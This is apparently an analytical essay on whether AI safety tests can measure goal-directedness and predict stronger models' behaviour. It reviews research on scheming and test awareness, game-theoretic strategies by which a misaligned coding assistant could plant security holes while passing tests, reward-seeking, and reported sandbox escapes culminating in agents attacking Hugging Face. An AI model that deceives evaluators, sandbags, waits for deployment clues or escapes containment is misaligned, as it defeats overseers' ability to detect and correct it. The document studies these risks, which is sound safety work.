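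The maximum score grows with the number of choices, which is a harder problem for anyone setting a limit. A mouse that makes 20 of these choices and finds the cheese 60% of the time scores 0.58 bits, slightly more than a mouse that makes one choice and gets it right 90% of the time. Dividing each score by its maximum ranks them more sensibly, at 3% and 53%. But after that division, a year of steady effort can score the same as one well-aimed step, although the year of effort is surely what people worry about.

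### What happened in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the goal square in the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between them. Wind blows the agent an extra square upward 30% of the time. The agent gains 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

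One experiment deliberately made the agent worse by replacing some of its moves with random ones. With one random move in ten, it scored 2.4 for pursuing the points, and with seven in ten it scored 0.003. (These scores use natural logarithms, so each unit is about 1.44 bits.) The drop is surprisingly large. An agent that made no random moves scored 37.8 in the other experiment, so a fairly small change in behaviour removed more than nine-tenths of the score. This is probably because an agent pursuing the points imperfectly would make minor mistakes more often than serious ones, while random moves are just as likely at the edge of a cliff as anywhere else.

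The other experiment used agents that played perfectly and made the goal easier, by extending it from one square to as many as four along the top row and down the side. The researchers scored each agent for pursuing the stated goal. They also had a small neural network search for whatever goal fitted the agent's behaviour best, as testers would have to do if they did not know what an AI was after. MacDermott and colleagues report these scores:

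| Length of the goal region | Score for the stated goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal gets easier, more ways of behaving reach it, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The other score hardly changes, because the agent keeps heading for the nearest goal squares and so looks like an agent that wants only those. (In the top row, the search did worse than the goal the researchers already knew. It can miss the best answer, so it gives only a lower limit.)

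The same reasoning applies to a test with a stray password. Picking up a password directly in its path is little evidence that a model has a goal of obtaining passwords, but working around two obstacles to get one is much better evidence.

One of the paper's theorems implies that a short test could in principle detect signs of long-term plans. If an agent's decisions can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, the agent must score at least as high on goal-directedness toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. But these signs may not reveal whether the agent is dangerous, because an agent that behaves well only to get released and an honest agent trying to do well would both score highly for passing the test.

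Nobody has yet shown that the method works on anything much bigger than CliffWorld. Testers need to be able to run many different strategies in the same environment, and the computation may be infeasible when there are many variables. Two almost identical agents can also get very different scores if an early difference leads them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues advise treating the score as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness. A low score may only mean that nobody looked at the right outcome.

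### How much of its ability a model uses

MEG mixes effort with skill. A mouse that craves cheese but has a poor sense of smell gets a low score. Tom Everitt, who also worked on MEG, tried to separate the two a few months later. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve the goal it has been given. Their formula compares three results:

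GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*_c − *R*₀)

*R* is what the model achieved, *R*₀ is what random choices would achieve, and *R*_c is what the model would have achieved if it had fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means that it fully used them, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one test, models were asked to build the tallest possible tower from two toy blocks, choosing from blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model's abilities should get it to 17 cm, but it builds a tower of 16.4 cm. It has beaten the random average by 1.4 cm when it should have beaten it by 2 cm, so it scores 1.4/2, or 0.7. A weaker model whose abilities should get it to 16 cm, and which reaches that height, scores 1 even though its tower is shorter.

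*R*_c is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what a model would do if it tried its hardest. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting the task into parts and testing each part separately. In the tower task, models can measure a block as often as they like, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. The researchers first asked each model only to find the height of one block and recorded its error. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower by a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the blocks that seem tallest.

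Another task gave the model the blocks' heights and asked it to plan two towers as close in height as possible, which requires thinking but no measuring. A third also required the model to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace the one it chose and a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia would interrupt it. The last task combined measuring, thinking and building. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks.

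No model used its full abilities on every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they too seemed to fall a little short on tasks that required measuring. Models usually fell short by taking too few measurements. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each and got readings of 10.17 and 10.29 cm for two of them. The typical error at that height is about 1 cm, so one reading of each block is not enough to tell which of the two is taller. The model wrote that it should probably measure again, but it didn't, and it built poor towers.

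A long conversation can also make a model perform worse, so Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length did not fully explain the shortfall. The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The first instruction improved its towers and the second made them worse, most clearly with five blocks, but even with encouragement it performed far below what its abilities predicted.

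The most useful result for building a scale is that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with exceptions among the Gemini models, when the researchers measured how readily a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task, although all the tasks involved stacking or measuring blocks.

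The method assumes that models perform as well as they can on the short tests. This weakness matters for safety because a model that held back equally on the short tests and the full task would appear to be using all its ability. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. A model trained to keep its answers short could skip measurements because it was pursuing brevity effectively. A model pursuing a hidden aim could likewise score low on stacking blocks.

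### What tests of newer models add

Those eight models are now far behind the best models. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before acting, but left them out because they often made up the environment's responses. Later work has used newer models but different tests, so it is hard to say whether models have become more goal-directed.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a test of commitment, in which people and models could keep their current goal or switch to a better offer. The researchers scored how strongly each leaned towards staying. People averaged 3.17, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49 and GPT-5 4.55. GPT-5 was more persistent than people but completed slightly fewer goals, averaging 36.7 to their 38.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each, so its persistence was "theoretically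 infinite" and the researchers could not give it a score. The scale is poorly suited to setting a limit because it cannot score the most persistent model. It also cannot distinguish devotion to a worse goal from inattention to the better offer.

A test that examines a model's internals can sometimes distinguish between such explanations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, as it navigated mazes. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, though someone watching only its behaviour might conclude that it wanted keys.

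They then trained a probe to reconstruct the model's picture of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, though the figure ranged from 37% to 88% depending on the maze. So the model often seems to have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate picture of the maze, and a purely behavioural score would have counted those moves against its goal-directedness. In a preliminary experiment, changing the activity at a single layer did not alter what the model did, so the probe may have found a picture of the maze without finding what determines the model's moves.

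### Whether the score is in the eye of the beholder

All of these researchers had to decide what would count as the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard argued in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (August 2025) that this choice makes objective measurement impossible.

Some of their objections to MEG concern strange cases. Suppose a black hole will swallow a mouse whichever way it turns. A mouse that wants to enter the black hole and a mouse that wanders at random behave alike, so MEG cannot distinguish them. This is correct but does little to weaken the measure. MEG gives both mice zero, which is the right score if it represents evidence of goal-directedness, since their behaviour provides none.

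Their objection about the content of goals is much stronger. It is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just food, and whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. Their AI example is a language model that blocks an administrator's access to the server it runs on. The model might be protecting itself or protecting its task from interruption, and it would behave the same way under either goal until somebody offered to finish the task on another machine.

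Adding a second mouse makes goal-directedness even harder to measure. If each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, the observer has to model each one's beliefs about the other, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This difficulty is practical as well as philosophical, because developers increasingly run agents in teams.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that anyone can find a network's goals by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that so many arrangements of weights can serve the same goal that networks with that goal share no common pattern in their weights.

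That experiment rules out less than they suggest. It compares the raw weights of separately trained networks, which is about the hardest way to look for goals. The maze researchers studied the activity of a single network and could recover a rough map and some of its next moves. The result is a good reason not to expect a goal detector that works on any model, but a weaker reason to give up on probes that testers fit to one model and check against its behaviour.

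In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, had reached a similar conclusion about agency in general. They argue that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a frame, meaning a set of choices about where the system ends, what causes its actions, what counts as a real goal and what counts as adapting. For example, if an AI model writes a program that keeps running after the model has stopped, somebody has to decide whether the program is part of the agent.

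However, a quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be useful, as speed does. Measured from the road, a car at 80 km/h is faster than a car at 60 km/h. Measured from a lorry travelling alongside the first car, the first car is standing still and the second is moving backwards at 20 km/h, so the second is faster. Police can enforce a speed limit because everyone measures speed relative to the road, and people use the road because speed relative to it is what matters in a crash.

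Testers could choose a frame for goal-directedness in the same way, by naming the outcomes that would matter in a disaster, such as whether the system controls outside computers and whether staff can still shut it down. If they then gave every model the same test, they could fairly say which one pursued those outcomes most strongly. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful, as long as people state the assumptions behind them and use them only in suitable settings.

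But a threshold needs more than a ranking. Even in a world as small as CliffWorld, scores can depend heavily on which goals the agents are judged against. The agent with one goal square scores twice as high as the agent with four when they are judged by their stated goals, but the two are level within the margin of error when judged by the best goal found. A rule that allowed scores of "no more than 20" would ban one of the agents or both, depending on which score it used. A speed limit works because a kilometre is the same length on every road, but nobody has yet found a unit of goal-directedness that carries over from one test to another.

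Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch agents interact in realistic simulations and record behavior such as persistence and respect for norms, without deciding what the agents want. This is close to an escalating test and has some of the same problems. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that running a dangerous system outside a controlled environment would be irresponsible, and that people may come to use agents in ways that no current simulation covers.

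### Why a high score need not mean danger

Even if these problems were solved and researchers agreed on a score, it would be a poor guide to danger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* counts a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a program that always found the single best move could score up to log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, per move, and nearly 200 bits over a 40-move game. An agent deciding whether to use a stolen password has two options, so that decision can add at most 1 bit to its score. Yet the chess program is harmless, because it can only move pieces and has no goal beyond the board.

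The scale that Everitt and colleagues use corrects for ability, which makes it a better measure of goal-directedness but a worse measure of danger. A weak model that uses all of its ability scores 1, while a much more capable model that uses half of its ability scores much lower, even though it may be able to do far more harm.

Low scores can be misleading too, because a system with a low score and access to a power grid could still cause a blackout through carelessness or because someone told it to. Everitt and colleagues add that people want some goal-directedness but not too much. They want a system to make money, for example, but not by fraud. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) expresses this mathematically. Unlike an ordinary ability scale, where more is always better, a propensity scale can have a lower and an upper limit for each task, and success becomes unlikely outside them.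 The paper gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15, compared with $10 and $5), so someone too cautious or too reckless will choose badly. Similarly, a research agent with too little persistence might fail because it gives up at the first error, while one with too much might break rules.

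### Whether a surface could replace the threshold

If danger depends on several things at once, the threshold is a boundary between safe and dangerous combinations of them, rather than a point on one scale. The boundary would be a line on a chart with two axes and a surface in three dimensions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer accepts a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and that there is a 10% chance that the agent's goal gives it a reason to do that harm. To succeed, the agent must also push on past a restriction, have the ability to do the damage and find the access open. Let *g*, *c* and *a* stand for the chances of these. If they were independent, the developer could accept

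*g* ≤ 0.001 / (0.1 × *c* × *a*)

| Chance that access is open | Ability 10% | Ability 50% | Ability 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | any *g* | any *g* | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | 2% | 1% |

An agent that pushes past restrictions 10% of the time would be acceptable on a well-sealed cluster but ten times over the limit in the bottom right cell. It is probably best to judge how much goal-directedness is dangerous separately for each cell. No single number can be right, because the limit changes whenever a developer improves the model or gives it another password.

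In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, scored from 0 to 5, combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. An agent with complete control of a simulated world scores 3, and so does one with minor effects on the physical world.

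Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these grades heuristics, with good reason, since very different systems can get the same grade. The chess program controls its board about as well as anything can, so it would get a 3, the same as a machine that can slightly alter a real water supply. Agents that work on real computers are also hard to grade. The grades distinguish between simulated worlds, worlds that an agent can affect only through people, and physical worlds where it handles objects, but an agent with the password to someone else's server doesn't fit well into any of these categories.

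The axes may not combine into an overall level. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which builds a theory of agency from biology, arranges autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness in a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. Testers could still use a partial order to compare systems. If one system proves dangerous, they should treat any system that is at least as high on every axis as dangerous too. But they couldn't use the order to judge a system that is more persistent than the dangerous one but has less access, and many real comparisons will be of that kind.

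Five levels on each of four axes make 625 combinations. Ruling out failure rates above about 1% in each combination takes 300 runs, so mapping the whole surface would take 187,500. Testers could skip most of these runs if danger always rose along each axis, because a safe result for one combination would show that combinations with lower levels were safe too. But danger may not always rise, since an agent that gives up easily can also do damage.

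The axes also affect one another, although the table assumed they were independent. A more capable agent is better at finding access that nobody meant to leave open, and a more persistent one makes more attempts to find it. The goal is the hardest axis to measure, because goals don't come in amounts and testers may not know what the agent's goal is. Testers could drop this axis by assuming the worst goal, as in a control argument. In the table, that would raise the 10% to 100% and cut every limit on *g* to a tenth of its unrounded value.

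Measuring persistence separately from ability looks more manageable. *PropensityBench* (2025) does this by giving agents tools that only simulate a dangerous ability, then sending messages that press them to finish the task. Because the tool supplies the ability, an agent that chooses to use it reveals a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides test questions that place models on propensity scales from −3 to +3. Such tests can place a system along one axis, but they don't show where the boundary lies.

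But a developer may not need the whole surface. A particular test only has to determine whether one model, with its known abilities and the access it will have for the next two weeks, is on the safe side by more than the likely error. This requires evidence from combinations close to that one. For a new model, the closest evidence usually comes from a weaker model or from the same model under tighter monitoring.

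## Whether tests on weaker or watched systems predict stronger ones

Developers who test in small steps infer how a new model will behave from how a weaker one behaved, and how a model will behave in real use from how it behaved in tests. Small steps are safe only if both inferences usually hold, and either can fail without the other. A model might behave the same in real use as in tests while its successor behaves quite differently. Or every model in a series might pass the same tests and misbehave once customers have it.

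In his Cold Takes post *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky wishes AI safety were more like car safety. Engineers crash cars on purpose, and the results predict fairly well what would happen on a road. If they miss a fault, it usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall.

Karnofsky uses two analogies to explain why a model may behave differently in tests and in real use. Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, but investigators later found that he had run a very sophisticated doping programme. Similarly, if testers see less deception after a round of training, the model may have become more honest, or only better at hiding its deception. King Lear divided his kingdom after hearing his daughters flatter him, and learned what two of them thought of him only once he had no power over them. Testers have power over a model throughout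 a test, so they can't observe what it would do without that restraint.

The gap between weak and strong systems is a separate problem. Karnofsky compares research on models too weak to deceive anyone to studying human medicine using only mice. He says preparing for AI far beyond human ability is more like preparing to meet extraterrestrials. He expected the lack of models capable of deception to be temporary, and by 2025 researchers had models that sometimes deceived people in tests without being told to.

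### What models do when they infer a test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers looked for covert actions, such as lying, sabotaging useful work or failing an evaluation on purpose. They never told a model to do these things, but put it in situations where doing so would help it reach a goal. They then used a narrow set of situations to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall and apply written rules against deception. Afterwards, they tested the models on 26 deliberately different evaluations, which ranged from software work to corporate settings and strategic games.

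| Model | Covert actions, before and after training | Runs that mention being in a test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% → 0.3% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

Covert actions almost disappeared, but the models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Counterfactual experiments on o3 showed that this reasoning makes covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models suspected they were being tested.

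Test recognition that o3 expressed in its written reasoning can't explain most of its improvement. If o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in every run where it mentioned a test, that would explain 4.5 percentage points of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions. The same assumption gives a looser limit for o4-mini, at 5.5 of 8.4 points. Recognition that a model doesn't write down could explain much more.

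Whether a model answers honestly can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested or watched. In one test, researchers asked o3 to grade a record of itself deliberately failing another evaluation, and told it that the company would not release o3 if anyone discovered that it had failed on purpose. Sometimes o3 answered honestly only because it had worked out that this was a test of its alignment. In rare cases it believed the developers' claim that they could not check its reasoning, and lied.

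Unlike the systems in Cohen's dilemma, these models did not pretend perfectly. They often guessed wrongly what a test was for, and sometimes misbehaved after guessing correctly. Apollo Research found no sign that they were pursuing long-term goals of their own. But during separate OpenAI training that aimed only to improve abilities and included no safety training, the model went from mentioning that it was in a test in 2.0% of runs at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one.

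Models can also cause trouble when they mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Some Claude models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation.

### A test as a game against the model

If a model can adjust its behaviour to a test, testers have to ask what its best strategy would be. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, propose using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will choose. Game theory can apply even to a system that has no desires and doesn't think. In one experiment, researchers checked digital organisms during certain episodes to prevent them from copying themselves too fast. The organisms evolved to copy themselves fast in every episode except the checked ones.

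Kovařík and colleagues consider a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it never catches the assistant writing insecure code, uses it 10,000 times. In their example, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and has the goal of planting security holes. The company might assume that a misaligned assistant behaves like a faulty machine, planting a hole in 1% of its answers in both testing and use. The odds that an assistant with a clean record is misaligned would then be less than 1 in 20,000.

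A strategic assistant chooses its own rate. If it recognises every test, it plants nothing until the tests are over, and its clean record is worthless. If it can't distinguish tests from real use at all, it has to choose one rate, *p*, for both. Suppose it gains 1 for each hole it plants in real use and nothing otherwise. It then maximises

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*

which is highest when *p* is 1 in 1,001. It passes the tests 37% of the time and then plants about 10 holes. A pass lowers the chance that the assistant is misaligned only from 50% to 27%, but the tests have also limited the damage. Doubling the number of tests would leave the 37% almost unchanged, because the assistant would respond by halving its rate, and it would then plant about 5 holes.

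That is fairly comforting for harms that add up, but less so for a disaster that only has to happen once. If the assistant cares only about planting at least one hole in real use, it maximises (1 − *p*)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰], where *n* is the number of tests. The same method then gives these results for a misaligned assistant:

| Tests before release | Chance it passes | Chance it acts at least once if released | Chance of both |
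|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79% | 91% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 39% | 9% | 3.5% |

Testers would need far more tests than there will be real uses, which is hopeless for a product with millions of customers.

The assistant may also get an occasional clue that it is in real use. Kovařík and colleagues show that its best strategy can then be to behave perfectly until a clue arrives, so more tests reveal nothing. Suppose it sees no clues in the 1,000 tests and again tries to plant as many holes as possible. Waiting is best if more than about one real use in 1,000 contains an unmistakable clue. If one in 100 does, the assistant passes every test and plants about 100 holes in real use. Adding tests strengthens its reason to wait, because acting without a clue becomes riskier.

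Some clues that a model isn't being tested are very hard to fake. Carlsmith points out that testers can't show a model what the world would be like if someone had cured cancer, or give it the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a challenge to codebreakers. A model could wait for a clue like these before misbehaving.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying these toy models directly to reality. In the models, for example, testers recognise every security hole, but a clever saboteur would choose holes that look like honest mistakes. The calculations are more useful as a guide to where testers should focus. Once an AI can plan around tests, making real use resemble the tests may help more than adding new ones, for instance by limiting the inputs the AI receives after release.

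### Why a model's answers may not predict an agent's actions

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask what the model would do, without putting the model in it. In one, the model is a babysitter who can either keep the child safe or expose the child to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers poorly predict what an agent built on the same model would do. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it information, stores its memories and carries out its commands.

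Their main example is a model that is due for replacement. A questionnaire would tell the model that its replacement arrives tomorrow, point out that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. An agent in the same position would find the news in an email, among lunch plans, office chat and a fire safety policy, with no mention of copying. It would have to see that the news mattered, think of copying itself, and do so through a long series of commands, adjusting to the result of each one. Its scaffold would also prompt it to plan and keep working towards its goal.

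Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out when set up as agents. Another group gave standard safety training to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. The UK AI Security Institute later reported a similar mismatch. One model attacked a real software project during a test, but when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary, and nobody yet knows how much models' actions as agents usually differ from what they say in conversation.

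This criticism does not apply to an escalating test that gives a real agent a real task, but it is a good reason not to fill the gaps in such a test with quick questions. It also raises a problem for developers who test agents, because customers can put a released model into scaffolds that the developer never tried. On one set of machine learning tasks, a better scaffold raised the share of a model's solutions that beat the median human from 13.6% to 59.1%.

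### One model at two stages of training

Ideally, researchers would study the gap between weak and strong systems by changing only a model's strength. They can come close by comparing saved copies from different stages of a single training run. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using copies of o3 from a run without safety training. They asked whether the model was learning to do what its developers wanted or what its grader, the automated process that scores its work, would reward. Behaviour alone usually can't distinguish the two, because the grader mostly rewards what the developers want.

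Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed. They used an AI to write thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers. They trained one copy of the model on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with those preferences swapped. The documents described only these preferences and not how AIs behave, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to finish a coding task.

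| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model kept its promise more often than the earlier one when it expected honesty to score well, and much less often when it expected honesty to score badly. A tester who saw only the 9% figure would have concluded that training had improved the model.

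The researchers found the same tendency in trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its choices between those other authorities changed much less. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please one authority and confirmed that they could use it to identify which one.

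Stating the grader's preference in the instructions would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer.

These results also make the gap between tests and real use look worse. A safety test is another form of grading, so a model that has learned to please graders will tend to pass, however it behaves when nobody is scoring it. It may also do this without mentioning the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity picked up signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never wrote about grading.

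Still, this was one training run, and most of the tests involved code. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), vigji reported trying to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear, but the two models differ in too many ways for anyone to be sure why.

A good theory would predict which training runs produce the effect. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a mathematical theory of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, which they checked on several training set-ups. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader rewards.

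Suppose, for example, that a model can earn 10,000 rewards in training. A trick that works on only one kind of task can earn 1,000 of them if they are spread evenly over 10 kinds, but only 10 if they are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds. The habit of working out what the grader wants could earn all 10,000 in either case.

The earlier essay *Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, it becomes dominant when training is varied enough. The variety required, plotted against the trait's initial rarity, is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. For example, if a trait ten times rarer required three times as much variety, one a hundred times rarer would require about nine times as much.

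If the theory holds for large models, developers could use changes in a model's training to predict some changes in its tendencies before testing it. That would be much better than extrapolating from old test results. But predicting that reward-seeking will increase is much less specific than predicting how often the next model will use a stray password.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers also need to know whether good behaviour survives a change of situation or of model. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported some encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation, so the training carried over a long way. Training models on documents explaining how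 Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

When the researchers trained models directly on cases like those in the test, the test scores improved but the results of separate audits did not. Similarly, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. How well such training generalizes seems to depend heavily on how developers do it.

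Results may also depend on the model. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios led to better behaviour on a broad range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those other models, and that the newer models had less room to improve.

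Later training can weaken what a model learned earlier. After teaching o4-mini rules against deception, Apollo Research and OpenAI gave it more training in skills such as coding. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the 8.7% rate before it was taught the rules, and the model began to treat the rules as slightly more optional. Developers who work in small steps keep adding training of this kind, so they can't assume that a model still has a trait because an earlier version had it.

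### Whether trends give usable warning

Even a real trend can be a poor basis for a forecast. In one run, mentions of being in a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Over another equal stretch of training, the share would reach 39% if it rose by the same number of percentage points, or 77% if the odds multiplied by the same factor, and we can't tell from two measurements which to expect.

In May 2026 Apollo Research made studying such trends its first priority and moved tests of current models to second. It explained in *Apollo Update May 2026* that those tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

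As with single tests, developers can learn more from bad results than from good ones, because a model that is pretending to be safe has no reason to fake a rise in covert actions. Trends can therefore justify adding protections much more easily than removing them.

Developers will also be able to run fewer tests safely as models get stronger. Carlsmith notes that an AI with powerful hacking skills may be dangerous to run on most networks, and one that is very good at manipulation may be dangerous to talk to for long. Unless containment improves as fast as the models do, developers will have less evidence about the models that worry them most than about weaker ones.

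In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra argued that the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face that July was a major warning and might be the last clear one. Cotra had helped investigate how the attack came about. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating involved a single agent altering the tests it had to pass, whereas the attack involved more than a thousand agents working together. Cotra thinks another such jump could give agents strong motives to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and expects them to be capable of it within about six months. The operation could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until the agents controlled its work on AI.

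Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from those earlier cases to an AI takeover. This is an informed judgement, because nobody has a scale for measuring how close an incident is to takeover. One large jump also doesn't show how large the next will be. The incident does show that a trend can surprise even people who follow it closely, since Cotra began the investigation expecting something far smaller.

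Cotra's argument is stronger on concealment. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and left plenty of evidence for human investigators. Agents that wanted to fool people would leave less, and companies might paper over any problems still visible. Suppose that agents cause ten serious incidents in a year. If people have a 50% chance of noticing each one, they will almost certainly notice at least one. If the chance is 5%, they have a 60% chance of noticing none, and the year will appear free of serious incidents.

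Some warnings have therefore come before any disaster, as supporters of small steps predicted. But the worst failure may still come without one. Developers have the most reason to expect warnings while agents still do little to hide their behavior, so a period without incidents should not reassure them much unless they can show they would have noticed an incident.

### What would show that extrapolation works

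The most convincing evidence would be a record of accurate forecasts that developers published in advance. Using only results from older models, they would predict how often the next model will use a stray password, hide what it has done or continue after being told to stop, and give a range for each. The forecasts would have to be more accurate than simply assuming that the new model will behave like the last one. They would also have to remain accurate when developers changed the training method or the scaffold, because surprises seem most likely then.

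Forecasters could use safe tests to practise predicting how a model will behave in dangerous situations. Testers would set aside one group of safe tests, perhaps those in which a model appears to control a company's servers, and ask the forecasters to use the results of the other safe tests to predict how the model behaves in that group. Carlsmith suggests studying transitions of this kind and is fairly hopeful about what researchers could learn. He is confident that a best friend would not commit murder if given the chance, though he has never tested this, and researchers can observe an AI in far more situations than anyone can observe a friend.

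Forecasting how a model will behave in real use requires records of that use. In November 2026 Apollo Research announced *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, in which six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, assessing models during training, in evaluations and in the company's own work. They could compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in that work. The comparison would be limited because staff also watch the models used inside the company, and a model that behaves well whenever people are watching would look consistent across both settings.

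One clear failure would count heavily against the method, for instance if forecasters expected a behaviour in fewer than 1% of runs and it appeared in half of them. Successes would build support more slowly, because many correct forecasts about one model still test only one step from one model to the next. If 20 new models in a row brought no serious surprise, the chance of a serious surprise at the next step could still be as high as 14%, even assuming that the steps were alike. At one new model a quarter, testing 20 models would take five years.

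## Whether a dangerous test can be contained

An agent can misbehave harmlessly in a test only if nothing it does reaches the outside world. In 2026, several of the world's best-equipped testers failed to ensure this. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' computers during tests, and in the worst case a routine measurement led to an attack on another company.

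### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out of this isolation, broke into parts of the company's research network and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

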